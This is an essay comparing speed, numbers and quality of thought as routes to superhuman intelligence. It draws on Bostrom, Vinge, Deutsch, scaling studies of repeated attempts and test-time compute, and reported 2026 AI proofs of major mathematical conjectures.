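But culture is not enough without the right brain. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son, Donald. After nine months Gua had not learned to say a word, while Donald had begun to copy her food calls. Seed and Tomasello (2010) think that humans share most of their basic understanding of the physical world with other primates, and that uniquely human skills evolved recently, along with humans' cultural way of life.

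Bostrom is therefore probably right that humans have a special kind of brain, but much of what makes it special seems to be its ability to learn from other people. The advantage of such a brain can take a very long time to appear. People have had roughly modern bodies for about 300,000 years and lived by hunting and gathering for most of that time. A machine with a better way of learning might likewise do only slightly better than a person at first. It would probably pull ahead in far less than 300,000 years, because it could start from human knowledge and share new discoveries with other machines almost at once.

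### Minds that merge

Vinge expected this kind of sharing to be central to strong superhumanity, his term for a mind that is more than a sped-up human one. He predicted that such minds would communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than those of speech or writing. They would copy and merge parts of themselves, and their self-awareness would grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a "society of mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many simpler agents. Some of its lesser parts might be roughly as intelligent as a person.

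By a rough calculation, more bandwidth could cut the time needed to pass on everything in an adult's memory from months to minutes. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult's brain stores about a billion bits. Passing on that much at 45 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range for reading, would take 257 days without a break. Vinge thought that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, which would cut the time to 17 minutes.

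Merging minds would overcome a basic weakness of groups, which is that their knowledge is divided among their members. If the thousand readers who each know only a fragment of the detective novel could merge their memories, one mind would have all the clues. Bostrom similarly thought that a group with sufficiently integrated members might become a single intellect, moving from collective to quality superintelligence.

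The receiving brain would still have to interpret what it was sent, because two brains store the same fact in different patterns of connections. Copying the pattern from one to the other would probably produce nonsense. Copies of the same AI do not have this problem until they have learned enough separately to store facts in different ways.

High bandwidth may even have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that humans form deep, abstract ideas because they can communicate so little of what is in their heads. To tell a colleague about a thousand experiments, a scientist has to find the pattern in them. A machine that could send all the data might never look for the pattern, or might form very different abstractions. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some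 degree, but leave open whether this is enough.

### Candidates for better thinking

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. Most of these advantages fit one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence better than the other two, though Genewein and colleagues do not sort them this way.

| Advantage | What it allows | Closest form |
|---|---|---|
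| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | Longer chains of reasoning, or more of them at once | Speed |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in mind, and memorising large parts of the internet | Quality |
| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | Speed |
| Lossless replication | Copying, pausing and restoring a mind with all its memories | Collective |
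| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Learning from what other copies have done | Collective, or quality if the copies in effect merge |

Working memory is the only advantage on the list that is clearly about the quality of thinking, partly because the list includes only advantages that grow with more computing power. A better way of thinking may not need more computing power.

**Working memory.** People can keep only about four or five items in mind at once. Bostrom suggested that a mind with more room might grasp at a glance relationships that people have to work out slowly. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, was less sure, because a sheet of paper already provides extra memory. Paper helps with multiplying large numbers, but it helps less with noticing that two lines of a 200-line proof contradict each other. Checking all 19,900 pairs of lines, at ten seconds each, would take about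 55 hours.

A larger working memory may also require much more computation. A commenter in *Superintelligence 5* supposed that the brain compares the items in memory in every possible order. Five items have 120 orders and nine have 362,880, so nearly doubling the memory would take about 3,000 times as much work. If the brain compares only pairs, the number of comparisons rises from 10 to 36. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so it is hard to predict how much a machine would gain from room for a hundred items.

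A mind could think better than a human by having faculties that people lack. Seeing takes a huge amount of computation but feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. People have nothing similar for engineering or computer programming and have to rely on slow general reasoning. Yudkowsky has proposed a "codic cortex", a faculty that would model what a program does as directly as our visual system models a room. Programmers already know how to prove that a program is correct, but it takes so long that they usually just run the program and fix the mistakes they find. Someone with a codic cortex might see the mistakes as easily as most people see that a chair is missing a leg.

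Thinking better than a human could consist partly of learning from fewer examples. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is loose, since the models learned many languages and far more facts, but the child clearly learns more from each sentence. A mind that improved on the child by the same factor would have to learn English from about 900 words, which is impossible because most English words would not be among them. Better learning can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data a mind needs, but the data must still contain the information to be learned.

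**Choosing what to try.** Suppose a problem takes ten steps to solve, with 30 options at each step. There are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible sequences. Someone who can tell which three options are promising at each step has only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to try. Good mathematicians and chess players seem to have this kind of judgment, though they often cannot explain it. This judgment is perhaps the most valuable item on the list, because it helps with any problem that involves a search. But a mind that discards the right option at any step will never find the solution.

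### Pencil, paper and enough time

One objection is that all of these advantages are only speed and memory. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He showed that one such machine, given the right instructions and enough tape and time, can carry out any computation that any other can. A person can follow the same rules with a pencil, so if thinking is a kind of computation, a person with enough paper and time could go through every step of a superintelligence's thinking. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that humans can in this sense solve all computable problems, and the reading group asked whether a quality superintelligence would then be anything more than a very fast human.

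Human error is not a serious problem for the argument, because repeating steps makes errors rarer. If someone gets 5% of steps wrong at random, doing each step three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about 0.7%, and more repetitions reduce it further.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch defends the stronger view that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the main passages. In his words, "human reach is essentially the same as the reach of explanatory knowledge itself". The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if our brains are only too slow or too small, computers can help, just as pencil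 and paper have for centuries. If the claim is that we would fail even with such help, he argued, it amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which he compared to an appeal to the supernatural.

Deutsch also guesses that every true AI would be a person in this sense. It seems to him that the ability to explain and related attributes, such as consciousness, arrived in humans in a single jump, and he knows of no plausible argument that any of them can be achieved without the others. If people can already understand anything that anyone can explain, AI++ could have vastly greater speed and better memory than us, but it could not have an explanation we are unable to understand.

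### Following, finding and understanding

A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with the example of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Participants in the discussion of Deutsch's book applied it to superintelligence. One wrote that a small child could learn all the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic without knowing what they were for, and would be unable to work out a forgotten rule. Similarly, a person who worked through a superintelligence's reasoning with a pencil might get the right answer without knowing why it was right.

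If a defender of universality replies that the person and the paper together understand the answer, then the mind that understands is no longer human in the ordinary sense. The same participant accepted that people who gradually added hardware to their brains might come to understand anything. Vinge counted such additions as a route to superhuman intelligence, so their possible success hardly shows that ordinary humans have no limits.

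Deutsch accepts that our computers are already universal in Turing's sense, but he thinks AI has yet to make the jump to universal explanation. Because his view does not depend on equating computation with understanding, Searle's example does not count against it. For the same reason, Turing's result gives it little support. An ordinary laptop can in principle run any program without being able to explain anything, so the fact that humans can run any program with pencil and paper does not show that they can explain everything.

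Someone also has to find the right program. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* imagined giving a monkey an incredibly fast universal computer. The monkey would know it wanted unlimited bananas but have no idea how to use the computer to get them. People would do better, but would still be limited by their ability to think of a useful program. Trying every program in order of length is impractical, because there are more than 10³⁰ programs of just 100 bits, the equivalent of about a dozen letters.

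On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether all humans can explain everything that the smartest can. He noted that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, and asked whether those adults could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Perhaps they could have, with enough time, interest and education. But if universality allows differences that large among people, it also allows an equally large difference between people and a machine.

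### Questions closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that there is at least one problem humans can never solve. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if the mind cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. A rat's mind is closed to things that a monkey can understand, and a monkey's to things that we can.

McGinn's example was how the brain produces consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains it. When we look inward, we find our experiences but not our neurons. Studying the brain with our senses and instruments shows us an object in space whose parts move and exchange signals, but no experiences. McGinn argued that any theory we build to explain those observations will contain more physical concepts of the same kind. If so, we have no way to arrive at the concept that connects the brain to experience, though a different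 kind of mind might find the connection simple.

Something can have a natural explanation that one kind of mind cannot grasp, just as chimpanzees cannot grasp quantum theory. This directly answers Deutsch's dilemma. Deutsch would say that humans are universal explainers and chimpanzees are not, but whether humans are universal explainers is the question at issue.

McGinn's argument has a weak step, however, because physicists have arrived at concepts such as curved spacetime that are far from anything people can see, so it is hard to be sure which concepts theorists will never reach. Dennett added that we understand the question about consciousness, whereas monkeys do not even understand questions about electrons. This gives some reason to hope that we could understand the answer, but no guarantee, since a five-year-old can ask why the sky is blue and still be unable to follow the explanation.

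A superintelligence could provide better evidence about whether some problems are beyond human understanding. If it explained consciousness and people understood the explanation after a few years of study, that would show the problem had never been beyond us. If nobody could follow the explanation, we would have trouble telling it from nonsense, unless it also led to surprising predictions that we could check.

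### Saving time in different ways

Even if no thought is closed to us in principle, many are out of reach in practice. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce one token, a computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A person who needed ten seconds for each operation would take about 257,000 years to work out one token by hand. It would be odd to say that this person and the model differ only in speed, although that description is strictly consistent with the objection.

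Even if all superiority is a matter of time and memory, one can still distinguish faster minds from better ones. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that faster hardware speeds up every task by the same factor, while a better method can make some tasks suddenly easy and leave others as they were. For example, to find out whether any name appears twice in a list, one person might compare every pair of names, while another with a better method sorts the list alphabetically and looks for identical names next to each other.

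| Names in the list | Comparisons, every pair | Comparisons, sorting first | Advantage of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 50 times |
| 1 million | 500 billion | 20 million | 25,000 times |
| 1 billion | 500 million billion | 30 billion | 17 million times |

If the person who compares every pair thinks 1,000 times as fast, they will finish first on the short list but last on the other two.

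## How far can speed and numbers make up for ability?

The person who thinks 1,000 times as fast could stop comparing pairs of names and look for a better method. One hour of outside time would give them 1,000 hours of thought, which is probably enough to invent sorting. So speed can sometimes make up for ability, but how much speed it takes varies enormously from task to task.

### Direct and indirect reach

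Bostrom distinguished a mind's direct reach, the tasks it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, the tasks it could do after building something better suited to them. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that depend on one another, numbers help with work that splits into parts, and quality helps with tasks humans can't do in practice. But as *Superintelligence 5* explains, each form could eventually lead to the others, so their indirect reach is the same. For instance, a fast mind could design a better mind, and a large group could design faster computers.

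The doubtful step is from speed or numbers to quality. The dog in Vinge's example would never create a better mind, however fast its own mind ran. The claim that all forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach, meaning that each could eventually create the others, therefore applies only to minds that are already good enough to do research on minds.

Even if many human-level minds could build a mind of much higher quality, doing so could take a long time. If the research took a million person-years, ten thousand human-level copies working at human speed would need a century, even if they could divide the work perfectly. A rival that had such a mind from the start would be a hundred years ahead.

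### One fast mind or many slow ones

Katja Grace argued in *Superintelligence 5* that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. A group has to divide the work and communicate, and none of its members is as fast as the fast mind. A mind running at 100 times human speed could do the work of 100 people by taking each person's part in turn, but 100 people can't replace the fast mind when each step of a task depends on the one before. If they worked on a proof with 100 such steps, 99 people would always be waiting.

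Her one counterexample was that a group often contains people with different knowledge and approaches, and so thinks more productively than any single person. She didn't think this counted in favour of groups as such, since one fast mind could use different approaches at different times.

Her answer works better for software than for people. Ten years of medical training would take the fast mind about five weeks of outside time, if it could learn from books and simulations alone. But a person who has spent months on one approach finds it hard to look at a problem afresh, while a program could go back to a saved copy of itself from before it started. A group also has the advantage when a task needs bodies in many places, such as nursing on 100 wards.

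It is now easier to pay for more attempts than for faster thinking, so the more pressing question is how far many attempts by a weaker mind can replace a single attempt by a better mind.

### The arithmetic of trying again

If each attempt at a problem has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

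1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 0.01% to 1% has the same effect as making 100 times as many attempts. On long tasks, a modest gain in ability can raise *p* that much. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A mind that gets each step right half the time succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. One that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about once in nine, which is about 110 times as often.

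The weaker mind needs far fewer tries if someone can check each step before the next one begins. It then needs two tries per step on average, or 20 for all ten steps, instead of about 10,000 steps spread over 1,024 complete attempts. This helps mathematicians who can test each part of a proof separately, but not a general who learns only at the end of a war whether the plan was sound.

The formula gives too high a result when it is applied to the average success rate over problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, for an average of 10%. With that average, the formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 65% of the problems. The true figure is 45%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that unequal difficulty always makes the true figure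 lower than the formula's.

Progress on a mixed set of problems also slows, because the first attempts solve the easy ones. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains that, under mild assumptions, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts shrinks like k^(−α), a power law in which α depends on how common very hard problems are. If α is ½, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts, and reducing it from 40% to 5% takes 64 times as many. If α is ¼, the same reduction from 40% to 5% takes 4,096 times as many.

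A run of failures can't show that *p* is zero. If the chance of success per attempt is 0.01%, 100 attempts will all fail 99% of the time, and that result looks the same as if the problem were impossible. More generally, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a test with *n* attempts per problem leaves the success rate for larger numbers of attempts partly undetermined, however many problems the test contains. Researchers can fit a curve and extend it, but other curves will also fit the data.

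For a language model, *p* is rarely exactly zero, since the model could produce almost any text by chance. But a chance of one in 10³⁰ is no more useful than none. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

### Search and training in board games

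Board games gave researchers an early way to measure how far thinking time can make up for ability. Chess programmers have long estimated that doubling an engine's thinking time adds roughly 50 to 70 Elo points, and less when the engine already has plenty of time. At 60 points per doubling, a program as strong as Magnus Carlsen would need about 10,000 times as long to close the 800-point gap to the best engines. A move that normally took three minutes would take about three weeks. The best engines need far less time than that to beat him, because they judge positions far better than older programs did.

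Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off more carefully in Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training. Each pair of versions played 1,024 games, and the best versions also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

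Ten times as much computing power in training added about 500 Elo points, until play was perfect. Jones then varied how many positions networks trained on the largest board could examine before each move, from 1 to 512. A network with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to match a less trained one. At that rate, each doubling of the search was worth about 130 Elo points.

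Whether it is better to add training or search depends on how often the program will play. Suppose training takes a million units of computation and searching takes one unit per move. Ten times as much training takes an extra nine million units and saves 14/15 of a unit on every move, so it reduces total computation after about 9.6 million moves. Extra training therefore makes sense for a program that will serve millions of players, but extra search is better for winning a single game.

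With more search, a given network's strength rose along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off, so a poorly trained network did not become a perfect player just by looking further ahead.

Jones found that a Hex player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games. He compared this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with 200 draws beats one with 100 two thirds of the time, because each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest. Perhaps a stronger Hex player has more strategies to choose from, though Jones admitted that the match could be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found a similar relation between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

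The training method, AlphaZero, is also a practical example of indirect reach. The network suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations finds somewhat better ones. Training then adjusts the network to suggest those better moves without searching, which turns the extra search into lasting ability and improves the next search too. On a 9×9 board, Jones's program went from random moves to perfect play in under three hours on one graphics card, without seeing any human games.

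However, each extra row and column on the board multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued, the same card would need about ten months for a 13×13 board. AlphaZero also relies on the rules of the game to determine who has won, and most problems outside games have no such rules for judging success.

### When language models try again

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a question. The model can use it for one long chain of reasoning or for many separate attempts. With many attempts, a checker has to pick an answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) splits success into two conditions: at least one attempt must be right, and the checker must rank a right one highest.

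The checker has to be very good when right answers are rare. Suppose each attempt has a 0.01% chance of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept about one right answer and 100 wrong ones. Out of a million attempts, it would accept about 100 right answers and 10,000 wrong ones, so the proportion of right answers would be no higher.

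Without a checker, one can take the most common answer from many attempts. This works even if most attempts are wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, the right answer will win a large vote. But if 40% give the same wrong answer, that answer will almost always win. A single attempt would have been right 30% of the time, so in this case more attempts make the result worse.

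Bay and Yearick measured both effects in records of mathematics problems that other researchers had released. In a more recent study, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (September 2026), a trained checking model helped to choose the answers.

| Problems and model | Attempts per problem | At least one right answer | Chosen answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
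| Competition mathematics, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters | 256 | 88% | 45% |
| Hard geometry | 8 | 60% | 38% |
| Hard geometry | 16 | 69% | 38% |

Voting did better than a single attempt, which was right 77% of the time in the first row and about 27% in the second. In the second row, nearly all of the gain came within the first 64 attempts. The model's 256 answers to a typical problem were equivalent to only about 13 different ones, and further attempts mostly repeated them. In the geometry study, doubling the attempts produced many more right answers, but the checker was hardly any better at picking them out.

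These models are small and old, and better ones make fewer mistakes, but larger models have also shown a gap between producing a correct answer and recognising it. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 496 tasks that involved web searches, programming, long documents and software tools. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks with at least one success by about half. The models succeeded less often when they had to choose among their own attempts, and in some cases their choices got worse as the number of attempts grew. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally gave worse results than letting the models judge their own attempts.

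The team also made five models work longer on a single attempt. Whenever a model tried to finish, the team told it to continue until it had used a set number of tokens (units of text). Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell. On search tasks, for example, the Chinese model Qwen3-235B improved up to about 112,000 tokens, but showed no further improvement at 128,000. Summaries of earlier work and feedback from GPT-5 could improve the scores, but accuracy still levelled off.

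Part of this decline may come from the method, which made models keep working after they had the right answer. They could then only keep that answer or lose it, and the researchers saw models abandon answers they had got right with less time. A person made to keep working on an exam might do the same. Models can also keep improving their answers for longer than they could in 2025. The Navier–Stokes agents were still making progress after more than three days, though they had the advantage that a computer could check a finished proof. Extra thinking helps less when the model has misread its input, and Google researchers found in November 2026 that it helped far less with questions about images than with questions about text.

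### The superhuman coder

Since speed, numbers and ability are only partly interchangeable, a definition of superhuman AI is clearer if it specifies each of them. The forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, did this for programming. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a "superhuman coder" is a system that meets four conditions:

- it can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, in every engineer's area of expertise;
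- it finishes such tasks 30 times as fast as that engineer, on average;
- the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers;
- running them takes no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

For a company with 100 engineers, this means 3,000 agents, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Other combinations of number and speed would do the same total work but would not be equally useful.

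| Agents | Speed compared with the best engineer | Work done in an hour | Time for a 30-hour task that nobody can divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 times | 90,000 engineer-hours | 1 hour |
| 90,000 | The same | 90,000 engineer-hours | 30 hours |
| 100 | 900 times | 90,000 engineer-hours | 2 minutes |

If the definition had required only 900 times the human team's output, all three would qualify. The limit on computing power also matters, because agents that used all of it would leave none for the experiments their code is meant to run.

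A system could meet all the conditions by writing only programs that the best engineer could also write, so in Vinge's terms a superhuman coder could be only weakly superhuman. The definition also does not completely separate speed from ability, because it measures how soon the agent finishes a task. An agent that thinks at human speed but finds much shorter solutions could also qualify as 30 times as fast.

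The AI Futures Project, the group behind these forecasts, has since changed its milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder with the "Automated Coder", which can take over all of an AI project's coding. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described it as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on the "Superhuman AI Researcher". It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

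The newer definitions are easier to apply to a real company because they depend on the total value of the work, not on three separate numbers. But a company could meet the definition of Automated Coder with either a few brilliant agents or a million mediocre ones.

The AI Futures Project expects further gains in coding to matter less and less once a project runs short of computing power for experiments, much as Amdahl's law would suggest. Progress then depends on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power to run 20 experiments a month. If one idea in 100 works, it will have a success every five months on average, and if better taste raises this to one in 20, it will have one every month. With ten times as many programmers, it could still run only 20 experiments a month. However, a project with a vast amount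 of labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments.

### Where numbers can replace ability

Numbers make up for ability best when each attempt uses few resources, right answers are not too rare, and a computer can recognise them. Hex, formal proofs and programs with thorough tests meet these conditions, as do searches through databases for a pattern that any one agent would notice. On such tasks, developers can also train a model on its successful attempts, so that the next model needs fewer attempts.

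Speed and numbers make up for ability less well when people must judge the answers. Choosing the most common answer from many attempts helps with mathematics problems whose answer is a number, but two legal opinions or business plans are almost never identical, so this method doesn't work for them. Speed and numbers help least when only one attempt is possible. A negotiator can't try 100 opening offers on the same counterpart, though a good simulation of the counterpart would allow some practice.

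The hardest question is whether large numbers of systems could substitute for the kind of insight that no human has had. Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies of a system does not make any one copy more intelligent. But they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. That seems right for the great majority of intellectual work, which some human can do. A new idea of the rarest kind might occur in one attempt out of a million. A billion copies with one attempt each would have the idea about 1,000 times, but someone would still have to recognize it among nearly a billion other attempts.

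## By which of these definitions has AI passed humans?

AI systems have gone furthest beyond people in mathematics, where a computer can pick out one correct proof from a billion attempts. In the autumn of 2026, they solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations. Models released the same year still failed at tasks nearly any adult can do, such as counting shapes in a picture.

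### Results beyond the best humans

Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where prime numbers fall among the whole numbers, in 1859. A standard formula estimates how many primes are below any given number. There are 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is wrong by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number.

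On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the proof fills 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent experts confirmed the proof the next day by running several different checking programs.

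Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the conjecture with two calculations on a matrix, a grid of numbers. For a matrix with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Written out in full for a 13-by-13 matrix, each has more than six billion terms. A shortcut gives the determinant in fewer than 2,000 steps. The permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

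On 24 November OpenAI released a proof, produced by an unreleased model, about how fast two matrices can be multiplied. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations for n-by-n matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible value to be 2. The model proved that it is exactly 9/4, so for very large matrices doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8. Kasanmascheff outlines the argument in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. A faster method could be used to compress networks that check lists for repeated entries, and that compression would break a known limit. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove an exponent above 2.

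Outside mathematics, some of the best evidence concerns persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople or elite debaters did. They then recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 percentage points on average, and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more. The AI was also nearly three times as effective at getting people to donate real money. The conversations were all typed, so the canvassers could not use their voices or facial expressions, and the results might differ in person.

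In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and found wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions or marking mistakes in all of them. These faults explained 63% of the apparent model errors they examined. The models turned out to be close to the maximum score on well-posed problems with definite answers, which are only part of a physicist's work.

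### Better thinking, or more of it?

A correct proof doesn't show whether its author thought better than other people or only longer. For the Riemann hypothesis, however, there was a standard to judge by before the proof appeared. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. If he was right, Claude and Alpöge did more than fast routine work. But Tao may have misjudged what the problem required, just as he misjudged the date when he suggested, five weeks before the proof appeared, that one might come in 2050.

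Specialists have begun to compare the proof with earlier work. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the October proof combined many ideas people had already toyed with, but that the new one looked completely different at first glance.

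*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account at length. Alpöge says he found the right direction by studying a simpler problem, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. As an example, he describes applying a chain of transformations to a sum over X whole numbers that picks out the primes. Claude suggested a chain of √X transformations, or 1,000 for a million numbers, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The suggestion looks like good judgment about what to try, but an outsider cannot know how many worse suggestions came before it.

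The quantity of thought could still explain a good deal. If the equivalent of 20 mathematicians, on average, had worked full time on the hypothesis since 1859, they would have spent about 3,300 person-years on it. Claude Fable 5.1 writes 23 times as fast as a fast typist. At that speed, 300 copies of Claude would produce as much text in six weeks as the typist would in about 3,500 working years. The figures of 20 mathematicians and 300 copies are guesses, and typing is a poor measure of thinking. But the calculation shows that 167 years of human failure does not rule out speed and numbers as the explanation.

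A human may also have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a proof of more than 900 pages without using AI, although he says it has problems and is far from ready.

A smaller result is better evidence of improved thinking. If six dancers stand in a row, two in green, two in blue and two in yellow, their colours can be arranged in 90 ways. By swapping two neighbours at each step, they can go through every arrangement and return to the start in 96 steps, with six unavoidable detours. In 1965 the mathematician D. H. Lehmer conjectured that something similar works for any number of dancers and colours. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) describes how Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, first proved this with AI's help in about 150 pages. In September he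 asked Claude Opus 5.5 to start again without showing it the long proof. Within a few hours it produced two new central ideas, and its proof took fewer than 30 pages.

Verhoeff had made the same request in March and got nothing useful. The person and the problem were the same, so the better result was probably due mostly to a change in the model. The shorter proof is also evidence against brute force, because it divided the arrangements into orderly blocks and connected them, and its Lean version shrank from more than 100,000 lines to about 35,000.

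*OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, points to a similar sign in the results of late November. Many of these results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with any number of dimensions). The article suggests that AI is now creating general mathematical tools as well as solving single problems. Human mathematicians had studied tensor geometry for decades, so the models were at least partly extending an existing tool, as most good mathematicians do.

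### Proofs and understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, object to measuring success by solved problems. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted on his blog, accepts that AI can solve major problems but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. People who solve a famous problem usually find new ideas on the way, which other mathematicians discuss and simplify for years until a student can learn them from a textbook. A machine can now produce the solution before any person has the ideas.

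Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in his proof. James Maynard, who signed the declaration, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026).

Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found a second important result in the matrix paper. They read the proof as showing that any circuit that checks a list for repeated entries needs a number of logic gates that grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had sought a result of this kind since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced the second result, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed it.

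Proofs and Prompts published two replies to the declaration in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, asked why anyone should assume that AI will become excellent at proving theorems but remain poor at understanding them.

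Doğan's question matters more for comparing minds than the medallists' main worry, which is whether people will understand the results. People could fail to understand a proof because its author understands far more than they do. Verhoeff's short proof suggests that models can sometimes find why a theorem is true as well as a way to prove it. A more direct test would be to have a model write a textbook chapter on the Riemann proof and see whether students could then use its ideas on new problems.

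### Sight and consistency

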